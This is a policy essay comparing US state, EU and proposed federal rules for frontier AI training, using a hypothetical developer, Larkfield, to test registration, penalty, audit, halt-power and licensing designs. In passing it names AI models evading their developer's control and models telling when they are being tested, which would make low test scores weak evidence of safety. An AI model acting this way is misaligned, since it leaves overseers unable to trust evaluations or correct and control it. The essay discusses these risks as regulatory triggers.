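From 1 January 2027, a large developer generally can't develop or operate a frontier model in Illinois unless it has filed a disclosure statement with the state's emergency management agency and paid a fee. Failing to file, or to correct false information, can cost up to $1,000 a day, according to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect the same day, also requires large developers to file disclosure statements, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins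 Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*.

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would impose a similar ban nationally and require little information from developers. Larkfield would have to give its names and addresses, its main owners and three contacts, but not the size of the run or what it expected the model to be able to do. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would publish a list of the developers that had filed, but could not reject a developer because its plans looked dangerous.

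This is very close to a licence in form, since the law forbids the activity without a current document. But nobody judges the merits, so Larkfield could file in the morning and start training in the afternoon.

A missing or false statement would cost Larkfield $10,000 a day, or $430,000 over the whole run, about 0.3% of the chip cost. The clause doesn't mention knowledge or materiality, so Larkfield would owe the money even for an honest mistake about a shareholder. The Attorney General could also ask a court to enforce this part of the bill. A judge could probably halt an unregistered run, but Larkfield would only have to file the form to resume.

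The bill's filing duty also begins only 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large frontier developer, which can't happen before it starts training a frontier model. If this is Larkfield's first run above 10^26 FLOP, the run will end at least 47 days before Larkfield has to file anything. A company also needs more than $50 million in revenue over three years to count as "large", so a start-up that had spent $3 billion on research and sold nothing would not have to file.

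Registration is still useful because officials would know whom to call and developers would have an official channel for reporting incidents. OpenAI lacked one when it sent its Medicare report to an address for public tip-offs. A filing duty also provides the underlying prohibition that licence offences need. A legislature could turn that duty into a licence by requiring developers to file their training plans and letting an official refuse permission.

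A rule modelled on US merger law would fall somewhere in between. Companies planning a large merger must notify the government and usually wait 30 days, and an agency that objects has to ask a court to block the deal. If Larkfield had to file its training plan and wait 30 days before starting, officials would have time to read the plan, but to block the run they would still have to prove their case to a judge.

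### What a false statement costs

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, makes large developers publish a safety framework describing how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. It also forbids materially false or misleading statements about those risks, unless they were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. In New York, the penalty for a false statement can reach $1 million the first time and $3 million after that. The same two figures apply to violations in Illinois, according to a summary of the state's law by Carahsoft, a technology distributor.

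The European Union can fine developers much more. The European Commission can fine a developer of a general-purpose model up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is greater, for giving incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in reply to a request. For Larkfield, which has a turnover of $40 billion, the maximum would be $1.2 billion. The Commission has had this power since August 2026. It can fine a developer that was merely negligent, whereas the British false-information offence requires at least recklessness.

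The FRONTIER Act would forbid a developer to knowingly "convey a false impression" in the report it must publish when it releases a new model. The ban would probably cover reporting only the 12% figure from Larkfield's four hacking tests. The penalty would be up to $1 million for each day a violation continues. But the report is due only on release, so the rule would not help officials check what a developer plans to train.

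Incident reports come sooner, but not always soon enough. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic supports California's AI law*, the Californian bill allows 15 days for reporting security incidents, more than a third of the length of Larkfield's run. Illinois and the FRONTIER Act allow 72 hours.

### Audits and licensed verifiers

Illinois will also require audits from 1 January 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* says that neither California nor New York has a similar rule.

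The FRONTIER Act also includes an annual audit, in which an outside firm would check whether a developer had followed its own safety framework. The framework is rather like licence conditions written by the licence holder. If Larkfield's framework requires training to pause when the model completes 30% of the hacking tasks, the auditor can check that it paused. Larkfield would pass much more easily if it set the threshold at 90%. The Under Secretary would set minimum requirements, so the audit's effect would depend a good deal on how strict those were.

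Larkfield could also change the framework during the run. The bill gives a developer 30 days to publish its reasons for a material change, so Larkfield could raise its limit from 30% to 50% on day 20, finish training on day 43 and publish its reasons on day 50. A licence holder would have to ask an official before raising the limit.

The largest developers, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would face a stronger check. They would have to hire an independent verification organisation to judge whether their safeguards were adequate as well as whether they had followed them. The verifiers themselves would need a licence from the Under Secretary, and would lose it if a model they had assessed turned out to lack adequate safeguards, unless they had reported the problem and recommended a suitable remedy. This would give them a good reason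 to be strict with customers they would like to keep.

A verifier must report at least every six months, so a 43-day run could start and finish between two reports. The verifier can still ask for records at any time, and must send a supplementary report within seven days of deciding that an earlier favourable finding no longer holds. Larkfield would then have to describe what it was doing about the problem. But the bill sets no penalty for continuing to train while the verifier considers the safeguards inadequate, unless the risk is serious enough for an emergency order.

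### Who could halt a run

Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Secretary could suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". The risk must be that the model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. It must also arise in one of the ways the Act lists, such as help with a weapon, a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or the model evading control. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* uses the same 50-person figure to define catastrophic risk.

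When the Secretary could act depends largely on the meaning of "imminent". The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one, and a catastrophic risk as one that is foreseeable and material. A literal reading might let the Secretary act as soon as a material risk existed, even if any disaster was a year away. A court might instead require evidence that harm was close. If Larkfield's half-trained model completed 34% of its hacking tasks on day 20, the Secretary could probably justify an order on the literal reading but would struggle to do so on the narrower one.

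The most useful point in *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, is that officials would see far more than they could act on.

For example, a developer would have to report any loss of control over a model, even if it hurt nobody, but the Secretary could suspend work only if a catastrophe was in prospect.

A first, provisional order could last up to 45 days, which is longer than Larkfield's run. Larkfield generally couldn't challenge the order in court until a final order followed, but it could ask for a hearing within the department, where the Secretary would have to justify the order. Final orders would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew them. An order would also bind anyone who knew of it and helped the developer continue, so it would probably cover a compute provider, whereas ControlAI's draft may not. The penalty for ignoring an order could be up to $10 million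 a day and, if the violation was wilful, ten years in prison.

Anthropic's draft bill would leave the final decision on halting a model to a federal judge in Washington, so the Commerce Department could not halt one on its own, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill*. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) adds that the danger justifying a halt must come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Press accounts describe a power over a model's release or use, so it may not cover training.

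Federal judges can issue temporary restraining orders within hours when someone shows that immediate and irreparable harm is likely. Evidence is a harder problem than speed, because a test score from day 20 doesn't show that 50 people are about to die. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

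The schemes compare as follows in early December 2026:

| Scheme | Status | Approval before training | Cost of a false statement | Who can halt a run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | In force | None | Up to $1 million | No official has a specific power |
| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | None, but developers file a statement | Up to $1 million, then $3 million | No official has a specific power |
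| Illinois SB 315 | Takes effect in January 2027, with audits from 2028 | None, but developers file a statement | Up to $1,000 a day for the filed statement | No official has a specific power |
| EU AI Act | In force, with fines since August 2026 | None | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million | Nobody, though the Commission can take a model off the market |
| FRONTIER Act | Bill in the House | None, but large developers file a statement | $10,000 a day for the filed statement, up to $1 million a day for a published report | Commerce Secretary |
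| Anthropic's draft | Private draft | None | Not public | A federal judge, if the power covers training |

### Whether the federal bills would replace the state laws

Neither federal proposal is close to becoming law. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records that the FRONTIER Act went to two House committees in July. Lau and colleagues report that its Democratic sponsor, Lori Trahan, is rewriting it and may go ahead without her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte. The July bill will lapse when the present Congress ends in January 2027. Senators John Thune, Amy Klobuchar and Ted Cruz have drafted a separate bill on catastrophic risks, according to The News International.

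The July text would stop states from imposing new duties on developers to disclose catastrophic risks, undergo audits or report incidents. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan names the laws of California, New York and Illinois as targets. The text would also bar state rules on catastrophic risk that make a developer obtain "approval" as a condition of training, so Illinois could not have turned its filing duty into a licence.

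Trahan's new outline, published on 19 November, would let states keep laws that protect the public better than the federal one, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). This change might allow a state training licence to survive. Technology companies want a single national standard. Matt Schruers, who leads the trade group CCIA, argues that conflicting state rules are especially expensive for small businesses (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

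An older Senate bill comes closer to licensing. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* reports that Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed compulsory government testing before release. The tests would still come after training, and requiring developers to take a test is weaker than requiring them to pass it.

### The case for requiring permission

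Smith and ControlAI favour control before or during training because some harm can't be undone. For example, a judge can order Larkfield to stop using a model, but can't give that order to a thief who has already copied it.

A licence also shifts the burden of proof to the developer. In *Licensing High-Risk Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Gianclaudio Malgieri and Frank Pasquale propose making some AI systems unlawful until their developers justify them. They are mainly concerned with discrimination, manipulation and inaccuracy, but the argument also applies to catastrophic risks.

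Suppose Larkfield's run would bring society $2 billion in benefits but might cause a disaster costing $1 trillion. On those figures alone, the run is worthwhile only if the chance of disaster is below 0.2%. Nobody can estimate such a chance accurately enough to say whether it is 0.1% or 1%, so the outcome depends on who has the burden of proof. The FRONTIER Act lets the run continue unless the Secretary can justify an order, whereas a licensing law requires Larkfield to satisfy the authority before starting.

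The objection is that Larkfield may be unable to prove its model safe. A low test score is weak evidence of safety, particularly if the model can tell when it is being tested, so an authority that insisted on proof would refuse everyone. Supporters of a ban would accept that result. Anyone who wants some runs to go ahead needs a lower standard, such as good security, honest test results and a rule for stopping.

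Officials can also refuse a licence without accusing anyone of wrongdoing. If Larkfield lets one employee copy the parameters, an authority can withhold permission until Larkfield fixes the problem. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary could halt the run only if the weakness created an imminent catastrophic risk. Applicants also have a reason to supply evidence, because they get no licence until officials are satisfied.

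### The case against requiring permission

Officials would have to decide what counts as safe enough, and there is no settled answer. Neel Guha, Christie Lawrence and colleagues argued in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (2024) that disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing could each fail to achieve their aims. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds an emerging consensus that developers should publish safety frameworks, but agreeing on what those frameworks should contain is much harder.

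The alternatives don't entirely avoid this problem. Under the FRONTIER Act, verifiers judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, a question at least as hard as any a licensing authority would face. But the Act lets several verifiers try different methods, and an authority could learn from them. In the meantime, a licence could depend on things officials know how to check, such as security and the number of chips.

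In *Licensing Is Neither Feasible nor Effective for Addressing AI Risks* (2023), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that governments couldn't prevent powerful models from spreading, because the knowledge was widely available and the cost of training was falling. They said licensing would instead concentrate the industry in a few companies. If most products then relied on the same few models, one flaw could affect all of them. They preferred to strengthen society's defences against misuse.

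Their argument about cost is strong over several years but weaker for today's largest runs. A run of 10^26 FLOP costs about $125 million in chip time at Larkfield's prices, so few companies can attempt one. A licence that delayed them might give others time to prepare defences. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* cites projections of about 30 models above that size by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Licensing would become harder as the number grew.

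The concern about concentration is also serious. If an application cost $5 million, a company spending $125 million on chips could pay, but the delay might hurt a start-up more than an established competitor with products on sale. Large companies can also influence the alternatives to a licence. Anthropic wrote a bill to regulate itself, and the draft covers fewer dangers than the company's framework of June 2026. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* lists automated AI research among four catastrophic risks, but Baker Botts' account of the draft's power to halt models mentions only the other three.

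Licensing could also harm open research. Few university laboratories could afford a training run that needed a licence, but many study models that companies have published. A licence condition against sharing a model's parameters would stop companies from supplying them. An authority could allow publication once tests showed little danger, but it couldn't undo the release if the tests were wrong. Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the research group fast.ai, argued in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) that governments should regulate what people do with AI instead of restricting who may develop it.

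Licensing decisions may also be political. When the Commerce Department lifted the controls it had imposed on Anthropic by letter in June 2026, it kept "the right to reevaluate", according to Tech Policy Press' *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). The FRONTIER Act would limit this discretion by making its emergency orders the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk, but the Commerce Secretary could still issue an order against the advice of the Under Secretary for AI Security. Anthropic's draft offers better protection because a judge would have to agree. A licensing law could borrow from both by requiring published criteria and allowing a quick appeal to a court.

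Finally, developers might move abroad. Heim and colleagues warned that rules for compute providers could have this effect. The state laws partly avoid the problem because they cover any developer whose models are available to users in the state, as Crowell & Moring explain. A licensing law could forbid the sale of models trained without a licence, wherever the training took place. That would matter to a company that wanted American or European customers, but not to a foreign government training a model for its own use.

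### Regulating companies instead of runs

Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argued in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, 2025) that rules should apply to the companies developing the most powerful AI rather than to individual models above a compute threshold. They suggested identifying these companies by something like their annual spending on AI research.

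This would deal with several weaknesses of using FLOP as the measure. If the law covered Larkfield as a company, it would apply whether Larkfield used 9 × 10^25 FLOP or 1.2 × 10^26, or improved a small model by training it on a larger model's answers. Officials could also look at security and internal use across the whole company. Spending is easier to verify than FLOP because accountants already audit it.

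The FRONTIER Act bases its heavier duties on a company's revenue and spending, and counts affiliates so that the company can't avoid those duties by splitting up. But it covers only developers with a model above 10^26 FLOP, and the Under Secretary could raise that threshold but not lower it. If algorithms improved, dangerous models could increasingly fall below it.

A spending threshold would miss a small company that found a much cheaper method, or one that stole a model and improved it. A legislature could require a licence from any company that spent more than a set amount or planned a training run above a set size.

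Larkfield could then hold one continuing licence, much as a bank does, and notify officials of each large run. Officials would already know the company's security, staff and record of forecasting test results, so they could examine a new plan in days. But a company with a good record might get less scrutiny just as it began its most dangerous run, so the licence could require separate approval for any run several times larger than the company's last.
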